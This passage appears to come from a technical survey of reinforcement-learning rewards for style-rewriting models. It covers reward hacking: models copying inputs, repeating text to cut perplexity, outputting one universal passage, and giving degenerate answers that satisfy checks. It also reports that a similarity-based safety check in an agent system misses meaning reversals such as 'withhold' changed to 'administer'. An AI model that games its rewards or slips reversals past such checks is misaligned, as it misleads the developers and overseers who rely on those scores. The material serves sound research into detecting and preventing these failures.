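Work on detoxification, which means making a language model less likely to produce insults and threats, had already shown less obvious damage. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried filtering the training data, filtering the outputs and steering the model during generation. They sampled 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 44% of prompts with the standard model, compared with 1% or 2% with the strongest combinations of methods.

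Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic, so lowering the score helped. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations the classifier still rated very toxic were false alarms. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would largely have meant removing harmless mentions of gay people.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text about women and minority ethnic groups, and text in African-American English. The standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about female actors. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces this kind of harm to the classifier's training data, in which dialect and mentions of minority identities correlate with the toxic label. A fluency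 score would not have revealed the problem, since Welbl and colleagues found that grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from the standard model's by at most 4%.

None of these methods used reinforcement learning against a combined reward, and the models continued texts instead of rewriting them. But the same incentive would exist for a model that removes insults from comments. If a comment begins "As a gay man, I think this idea is idiotic", removing "As a gay man" might raise the score, just as removing "idiotic" might.

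### Similarity: copies

If similarity is the cosine between source and output, a copy scores exactly 1 and every genuine rewrite scores less. BLEU, an older measure, also gives a copy the maximum score when the output is compared with the input, as *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) points out. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) recounts that in sentiment transfer, copies got the highest BLEU even when the comparison was with human rewrites. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) suggests that either the published systems had not beaten copying or BLEU is a poor measure when used alone.

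In early versions of Zogaj and colleagues' training, the similarity reward kept increasing as the cosine approached 1, which encouraged copying. The model made only minimal edits, and its output collapsed sooner. They replaced this with a fixed reward of +0.5 when the cosine was at least 0.70 and −0.5 when it was lower. Staying closer to the source than 0.70 then earned no extra reward, but the new reward also didn't penalise changes of meaning that left the cosine above that threshold.

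### Similarity: small edits that reverse the meaning

Many edits that change a text's meaning leave the cosine very high. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual definition of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other edits that change the meaning but keep nearly all the words, such as swapping subject and object ("the client paid the agent") or attaching an adjective to the wrong noun.

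Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check from a working system of AI agents. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, which had similarities from 0.832 to 0.9997. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" left the similarity at 0.9608.

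A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in much the same range as the broken ones, from 0.869 to 0.993. Frias measured the overlap with AUROC, the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a broken one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Change of meaning | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
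| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A condition disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

For the first two kinds of change, the broken rewrite nearly always scored higher than the faithful one because it kept more of the original wording. In Frias's texts, a reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a complete restatement with the same meaning shared about 6%. A formal rewrite is usually a restatement. Turning "can't do 3 on tuesday cos my kid's sick" into formal English changes most of the words, which should lower the similarity score somewhat. Then changing "three" to "four" should barely lower it further.

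Embeddings contain some information about such reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. But wording usually varies too, and its effect is larger. Even with one of the best models, the safety check did no better than guessing on new texts. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second. The samples are small, with ten pairs per condition in the matched comparison and a single deployed system, so the exact figures may not carry over to other embedding models or to style rewriting.

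### Similarity: leaving out and piling on

Some similarity rewards compare words or points one by one, and the direction of the comparison creates its own loophole. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) rewards the average

$$\underset{j}{\text{mean}}\;\max_{i}\;e(y_j)\cdot e(x_i)$$

where $e$ gives the embedding of a token. For every token $y_j$ of the output, the formula finds the most similar token $x_i$ in the source. This is a measure of precision, meaning the share of the output that has support in the source. It has no term for source words that the output leaves out. "My child is ill" could therefore score well as a rewrite of the message about Tuesday, although the meeting has vanished.

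Recall, by contrast, measures how much of the source or reference the output covers, so it penalises omissions but not additions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and write a critique of them, rewarding it for making the same points as a human critic. When the reward was based on recall, the model learned to write too many criticisms, because each extra one might match a human point and none was penalised. The training reward rose, but benchmark results got worse.

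A test on ordinary critiques had given no hint of this. Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques by hand and compared several similarity measures with the labels. Recall came out on top with 94% agreement, against 86% for F1 with the same scoring model and the same lists of points. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Wang and colleagues trained with F1 anyway, using a version that compared only the core points of each critique, and it worked better than rewarding the final verdict alone. In longer runs, the model learned to exploit F1 too, by repeating identical criticisms. Presumably each repeat counted as another match. A critique with one correct and one wrong point has a precision of 1/2, but stating the correct point four times would raise it to 4/5. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

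A rewriting model could do the equivalent of piling on criticisms by keeping the source sentence and adding a formal version after it. The reconstruction reward that Luo and colleagues used may be exploitable in this way, because it depends only on whether a second model can recover the source from the output, and extra text does not necessarily make that harder.

### Universal translations

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports outputs with no connection to the source, unlike the exploits described so far, which keep some. The researchers trained translation models by imitation, then fine-tuned each one to raise a single metric. During fine-tuning, the model proposed 12 translations for each source sentence, and training shifted probability towards those with better scores. One of the metrics was BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how well a translation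 matches a human reference.

During English-to-German training, BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET, another neural metric, went from positive to negative. The model had started giving the same answer to many different inputs, a clumsy German passage that praised a hotel's location and helpful staff and included the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two nearly identical versions of this passage made up more than a third of the outputs on a test set of 3,003 sentences. The passage scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine.

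Yan and colleagues think the passage came from the translation data, which contained many hotel reviews. Sentences like these were easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT's training data came partly from the same sources, which may explain why they scored so highly. Training on BERTScore, by contrast, left the other metrics stable or slightly improved, and training on BLEURT caused no collapse when the target language was English. So a learned similarity score doesn't always have a universal answer, but when it does, a developer may not discover this until training produces that answer.

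They found a milder version with BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities to compare texts. When they rewarded the probability of the reference given the translation, the model could add a particular meaningless suffix to a correct translation without lowering the score. Luo and colleagues' reconstruction reward has the same form, with the source in place of the reference, so it might have the same weakness.

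Rewarding similarity can also work well. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), a model trained by GRPO with an embedding-based reward wrote the explanations that three outside language models rated highest. Its rating was 88 Elo points above the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. But in rewriting, unlike in explaining an answer, a copy of the input already earns the top similarity score.

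### Fluency: predictable and repeated text

Perplexity equals $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the text's tokens. It became the standard measure of fluency in style transfer before anyone had shown that it suited the task. In 2019, *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* noted that perplexity's correlation with human judgments of style-transfer outputs was unknown.

Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model usually predicts it again with near certainty. Each repeat adds tokens with a log-likelihood close to zero, which raises the average. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −1.5, for a perplexity of 4.5. If 80 repeated tokens follow it, each at −0.1, the average rises to −0.38 and the perplexity falls to 1.5, so the text scores as much more fluent.

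A model can learn this exploit quickly during training. When Yan and colleagues optimised a German-to-English translation model for BARTScore, its most frequent outputs were long strings of "Mallorca!" The researchers suggest that metrics based on a model's own probabilities favour text that is easy to generate.

A grammaticality classifier avoids this problem because it does not average over predictable tokens, but it can miss other problems. Zogaj and colleagues rewarded both a high score from a CoLA classifier and a low error count from LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. At the checkpoint they selected, well before the collapse into high-fives, LanguageTool found 1.36 errors per text, compared with 3.45 in the originals. But on a scale from 1 to 100, ten human raters gave the rewrites lower scores than the originals, with 67.1 versus 69.8 for grammar and 60.0 versus 67.1 for naturalness.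 Some of the loss in naturalness was to be expected, because the main reward favoured unusual idioms.

### A likelihood reward that made answers worse

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding likelihood to a reward that does not measure text quality. The requests carried extra constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program can check whether an answer meets the constraint but not whether the answer is good, so Yoon and colleagues had language models rate the answers from 1 to 10.

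Even leading models sometimes give a worse answer in order to meet the constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00.

Training on the automatic checks made this worse. Across five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one trained model answered only "config". Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the trained model newly met the constraints. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model had met them before training, so the difficulty of satisfying harder constraints does not fully explain the loss.

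Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The checks cover the first factor, which is the probability that the response meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second, which is the probability of the response given the request alone. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so including the second factor should discourage that response.

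Rewarding likelihood directly, the obvious remedy, lowered the quality rating of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, from 3.98 to 1.91. During training, each response that met at least one constraint received a bonus of $\alpha e^{\ell}$, with $\alpha=0.1$, where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the response under the reference model, given only the request. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the responses became highly repetitive, with only 18% of their two-token sequences distinct, compared with 71% before training.

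The bonus caused only part of the drop. Training on the checks alone had already brought this model down to 2.16. The responses in that run were improbable and short, averaging 152 tokens. Adding the bonus made them long, predictable and slightly worse still. The bonus was small, at about 0.02 for a typical response before training and 0.05 afterwards, compared with 1 for meeting all the constraints. But GRPO can make such a small difference important. When all the samples for a prompt meet the same constraints, only the bonus separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the gap.

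### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues then replaced the open-ended bonus with one that the model earns only within a range of likelihoods. They named the method CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. Before training, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. Both get a log-likelihood given the request alone. The constrained response sets the lower bound $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained one sets the upper bound $\ell_1$. The reward is

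$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if }\ell<\ell_0\\[2pt] r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \text{if }\ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }\ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints that the response meets, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when that share is above zero and 0 otherwise. Within the range, the bonus is the same for every response, so making the text more predictable earns nothing extra. Above the range, the response loses even its reward for meeting the constraints. If the two bounds come out in the wrong order, the model keeps the ordinary reward up to $\ell_1$ and gets nothing above it.

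The results for Qwen3-1.7B show why the method needs both bounds.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
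| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the model went back to giving very short answers. Without the upper bound, its responses grew longer and more predictable, although the damage was much smaller than with the direct bonus.

Over all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and kept quality about where it started, at 4.59, but it gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction to do so. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the untrained model. On three other benchmarks that test broader requirements, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone beat them in only 14.

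CALIF assumes that the reference model already answers the plain request well, and the quality ratings come from language models. Yoon and colleagues did not test CALIF on style rewriting, but the principle should still apply, so a fluency reward could stop rising once the output is as likely as ordinary text in the target style. Liu and colleagues' perplexity reward has no such cut-off and keeps rewarding more predictable text.

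### What the other two scores catch

Many of these exploits score poorly on at least one of the other rewards. Here are four possible outputs for the message "sorry, can't do 3 on tuesday cos my kid's sick, thursday?", with their likely scores.

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source, copied | Low | High | Fair |
| "I regret to inform you of a change to our arrangements." | High | Low | High |
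| "Regrettably Tuesday three child ill cannot Thursday possible meeting." | Uncertain | Fairly high | Low |
| "My child is ill, so I cannot meet on Tuesday at four. Is Thursday possible?" | High | High | High |

A low score only helps to catch bad text if it is combined with the other scores for the same output. Krishna and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless system for formality transfer, which copied 40% of its inputs and answered the rest with random formal sentences. When they averaged each score over the whole test set and took the geometric mean of the three averages, the useless system got 58.9, slightly ahead of two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When they multiplied the scores for each sentence before averaging, it got 7.3 and the published systems got 20.0 and 18.6.

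Reward training avoids that mistake because it scores every output separately. But when the rewards are added up, a large gain on one can still offset a loss on another. In the Guinness example, going from the readable rewrite at step 2,000 to the string of high-fives raised the translation difficulty reward by about 1.15. Falling below the similarity threshold would have lowered the total by 0.8. The output avoided the heaviest length penalty because its seven high-fives were still more than half the source's word count. The acceptability classifier could have subtracted up to 1.0 more, but the collapse still happened.

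The rewrite with the wrong time is harder to deal with, because none of the three scores is low. Its style and grammar are faultless, and Frias's results suggest that the changed number would barely affect the cosine similarity. One of the rewrites that Zogaj and colleagues present as fluent may have a similar problem. The source described a celebrity's "attempt to flog poshness to the little people", meaning to sell luxury to the public, but the rewrite had the celebrity "slumming it with the common folk". Zogaj and colleagues do not report the similarity score for this sentence.

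A developer can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers, names and dates in the source and the output. This would flag "four" in place of "three", but not "should" in place of "must". For that kind of change, every faithful rewrite in Frias's first set of texts had a lower similarity score than every broken one.

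## Which score dominates when several are added together, and does rescaling help?

Adding the style, similarity and fluency scores with equal weights rarely gives them equal influence on training. GRPO compares outputs for the same source, so a score matters only to the extent that it differs between those outputs. For example, a style classifier might give four rewrites scores ranging from 0.06 to 0.95, while their similarity scores all lie between 0.78 and 1.00. The style score would then largely decide which rewrites become more likely.

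### Spread and influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each reward. Let the total reward be $R=R_1+\ldots+R_K$, with any weights already included in the $R_i$. For outputs from one source, let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. With many samples, the advantage is $A=(R-\mathbb{E}[R])/\sigma$. Subtracting a constant does not affect a covariance, so

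$$\text{Cov}(R_i,A)=\frac{\text{Cov}(R_i,R)}{\sigma}=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma}$$

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the total is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the total's. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}\approx5.10$, so the correlations are $1/5.10\approx0.20$ and $5/5.10\approx0.98$. With equal weights, the second reward accounts for 96% of the variance in the total. Multiplying the first reward by five would give them equal influence.

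When rewards conflict, the one with less spread can even correlate negatively with the advantage, as in the four rewrites of "Wow, I am very dumb in my observation skills" that illustrated a training step. Their scores have standard deviations of 0.37 for style, 0.08 for similarity and 0.09 for fluency. With equal weights, the correlations with the advantage are 1.00 for style, 0.99 for fluency and −0.96 for similarity. Training on this group would lower the similarity score even though the developer is rewarding it. Any genuine rewrite lowers similarity somewhat, but the similarity reward is too weak here to limit the decline.

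The imbalance comes from adding the rewards, not from dividing by the standard deviation. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that GRPO divides the advantages of all outputs in a group by the same standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, therefore has the same imbalance.

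### When the main reward is constant

The division does matter when the dominant reward is the same for every output in a group, as can happen with the small likelihood bonus that Yoon and colleagues tested. If only fluency $s_i$ varies, with a small weight $\lambda$, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The weight cancels, so the small reward has as much effect as a large one would.

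Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on tasks that included ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An agent earned 10 points for completing a chore and a small extra reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. Many groups contained only failed attempts. Within those groups the main reward was constant, so the advantages depended on the small rewards. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting their surroundings almost perfectly but completing almost no chores.

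Reducing the weight of the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 left final success at about 1%, and the advantages stayed about the same size. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored success to its level without the prediction reward.

A rewriting model could reach a similar state late in training, once nearly every output satisfies the style classifier. Even a fluency reward with a small weight might then have a large effect on many groups. Wang's agents faced a very different task, so this is an inference from the algebra.

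### Accuracy against readability in translation

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. Multiplying a score by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference, so the developer doesn't need to convert the scores to comparable units.

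The method was tested on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and jReadability, a readability score for Japanese. This resembles style transfer, with readability as the style and BLEURT as a check on meaning, but BLEURT compares the output with a human translation, and there was no separate fluency reward. The three models had about 3 billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged their translations against those of the untrained model.

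| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
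| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and some of its outputs eventually contained no Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it replied in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This reply scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. Llama did only a little better under Dr. GRPO, with a win rate of 42.6%.

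The spreads of the two scores help explain this. On the test texts, the standard deviation was about 0.07 for BLEURT and 0.2 for readability. If the two scores were uncorrelated, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage would be about 0.33 and readability's about 0.94. If the correlation between the scores were below about −0.35, BLEURT would correlate negatively with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues did find a negative correlation between the rewards, though they measured it during MO-GRPO training. The calculation is rough because the published spreads are across different texts, while GRPO compares outputs for the same text.

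A fall in one proxy does not by itself prove harm. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Sarashina, a Japanese model, with GRPO, BLEURT fell from 0.66 to 0.62, yet the judge preferred the trained model's translations 66.0% of the time. BLEURT may have given lower scores to simplifications that made the text easier to read. With Qwen, MO-GRPO barely changed either score, but the judge preferred its translations in 88.8% of comparisons, so the two rewards clearly did not measure something that affected the judge's choices. There were no human ratings to confirm the judge's preferences.

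MO-GRPO may not need to recalculate each reward's variance for every group. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the reward hacking, though the results were slightly worse. They warn that fixed values could make training unstable when the texts come from different domains, because the variances differ between news, fiction and social media.

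Balancing rewards that conflict can also leave a model almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned preference score with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. The researchers regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained little from the training.

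### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method to solve a different problem. Suppose there are two outputs per prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group the total rewards are (0, 1), and in another they are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups the advantages (−0.71, +0.71), although the better output meets one requirement in the first group and two in the second. This happens because, with only two outputs, unequal totals are always the same number of standard deviations apart.

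GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives (−0.71, +0.71) for the first group and (−1.41, +1.41) for the second. It then normalises the sums over the whole training batch, so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

In this example, both methods rank the outputs identically within each group. GDPO changes only how strongly the second group affects training compared with the first. In larger groups, it can also separate outputs that have equal totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO gives such outputs equal advantages even when the scores are continuous, as they usually are in rewriting. GRPO therefore gives the same advantage to a rewrite with 0.9 for style and 0.6 for similarity as to one with 0.6 and 0.9. GDPO normalises each score separately, so it favours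 the rewrite that does better on the score with less spread. This may not be an improvement, because a developer who adds raw scores with equal weights has implicitly treated the two rewrites as equally good.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These were the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

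| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate. GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and exceeded the length limit less often. On easier problems the two were often close, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

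On coding tasks with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its answers were too long.

Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, its average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in mathematics, from an average accuracy of 33.2% with GRPO to 42.6% with GDPO. However, *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO's accuracy can collapse when the length reward is easier to earn than the correctness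 reward. None of these experiments involved style rewriting.

### Changing the weights when one reward is easier

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned the full reward for length, an easy objective, within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered, more fully under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

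Giving the easy reward, length, a smaller weight had little effect in a test on DeepSeek-R1-7B until the reduction was large. The weight for correctness stayed at 1, while the weight for length was lowered from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. It clearly increased only at 0.25.

Wang's algebra suggests one reason why changing the reward weights has little effect under GRPO. On a hard problem, every answer in a group may be wrong, so only length separates the rewards, and its weight cancels when GRPO normalises them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward and was almost as insensitive to them.

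Liu and colleagues then gated the length reward, giving it only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.3%, while 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers.

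In rewriting, it is not always clear which reward is easy to raise. A model can raise the similarity score immediately by copying, and may be able to raise the style score quickly with stock phrases. The gating experiment also depended on a reliable test of correctness, which rewriting lacks.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, proposed training a separate policy for each reward and combining the policies when generating text. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy on outputs that do badly on at least one reward. To choose the next token, it adds the logits of the positive policies and subtracts those of the negative one:

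$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the policy for reward $k$, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the negative policy. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells it which one to use. With style, similarity and fluency rewards there would be four policies. The system can run them in parallel, but memory use and computation still grow with the number of policies.

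The weights can be changed after training. In a test with three positive policies, giving one a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each produced the best result on the favoured policy's measure. A rewriting tool could therefore let people choose a less formal version without retraining the model.

PRISM's largest gain was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where it scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Much of this gain came from better formatting. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 81.3% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26.3% for GDPO, while accuracy was 33.0% compared with 28.4%. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM's overall score was only 0.6 points higher than the best alternative's. Liang and colleagues also trained on continuous scores for helpfulness and safety, which are closer to the scores used in rewriting. In that setting,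 PRISM averaged 3.41 on one benchmark, compared with 3.26 for GRPO on summed rewards.

In theory, combining policies leads to much the same result as combining rewards. The best policy for a single reward $R_k$ with a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R_k/\beta)$. If the weights sum to 1 and there is no negative policy, then

$$\prod_k\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_k/\beta}\big)^{\alpha_k}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\alpha_kR_k\Big)$$

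This product over whole outputs is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Adding logits token by token only approximates it, and the negative policy changes the result further. Liang and colleagues argue that the practical benefit comes from training, because conflicting rewards no longer compete in the same update. But the combined policy will still favour a rewrite with the wrong meeting time if its style, similarity and fluency scores are all high.

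### Balanced scores can still be wrong

Normalising each score separately can even increase the reward for a bad output. The table compares two ways of combining the scores for the four rewrites of the "observation skills" sentence. The second column of numbers is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that the two columns are comparable.

| Output | Advantage, raw scores added | Advantage, each score normalised first |
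|---|---|---|
| The source, copied | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| The copy with "foolish" for "dumb" | −0.90 | −1.08 |
| "I do not have good observation skills." | +1.26 | +1.12 |
| "I am very unintelligent and I don't have good observation skills." | +0.69 | +0.86 |

The rescaling gives similarity more influence, which helps the "unintelligent" sentence because its similarity score is high despite its wrong meaning. Similarity still has a correlation of −0.90 with the advantage, because style and fluency rank these four outputs in the same order and together outweigh it.

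Normalisation can also magnify meaningless differences. Suppose the fluency scores of four rewrites are 0.96, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.97. Few readers would notice a difference that small, but after normalisation the scores become −1, +1, −1 and +1. Fluency then affects the advantages about as much as a style score ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 would. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting after normalisation can be a problem when some goals matter more than others or some reward models are less reliable. They suggest adding weights for importance or confidence, so the developer still has to judge the quality of each score.

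Repairing a faulty score can help almost as much as rescaling it. Ichihara and colleagues also trained Llama to translate from English into Chinese, with BLEURT and a different readability score as rewards. GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, and its win rate against the untrained model was 33.2%. With MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6% and the win rate was 71.7%. They then added a large penalty to the readability score whenever a language detector did not recognise the output as Chinese. With this change, 1.2% of plain GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese and its win rate rose to 71.5%, while MO-GRPO's rose to 74.0%. However, a developer has to notice the problem before adding such a penalty, and MO-GRPO prevented most of the non-Chinese outputs without it.

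## Can weights, products or conditions keep the scores in balance?

Ichihara and colleagues penalised text that was not in Chinese, which made the right language a condition for a good readability score. A developer can treat style, similarity and fluency similarly by multiplying the scores, using only the lowest one, or rewarding style only when the other two are high enough.

### Four rewrites under four rules

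The table shows four possible rewrites of one message, with invented scores. The gated reward in the last column equals the style score if similarity and fluency are both at least 0.75, and is zero otherwise.

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Mean | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the source | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A sound rewrite | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
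| Keyword stuffing | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| A polished rewrite with a wrong date | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If we leave out the rewrite with the wrong date, keyword stuffing has the highest mean because its perfect style score makes up for its clumsy grammar. The sound rewrite comes first under the other three rules.

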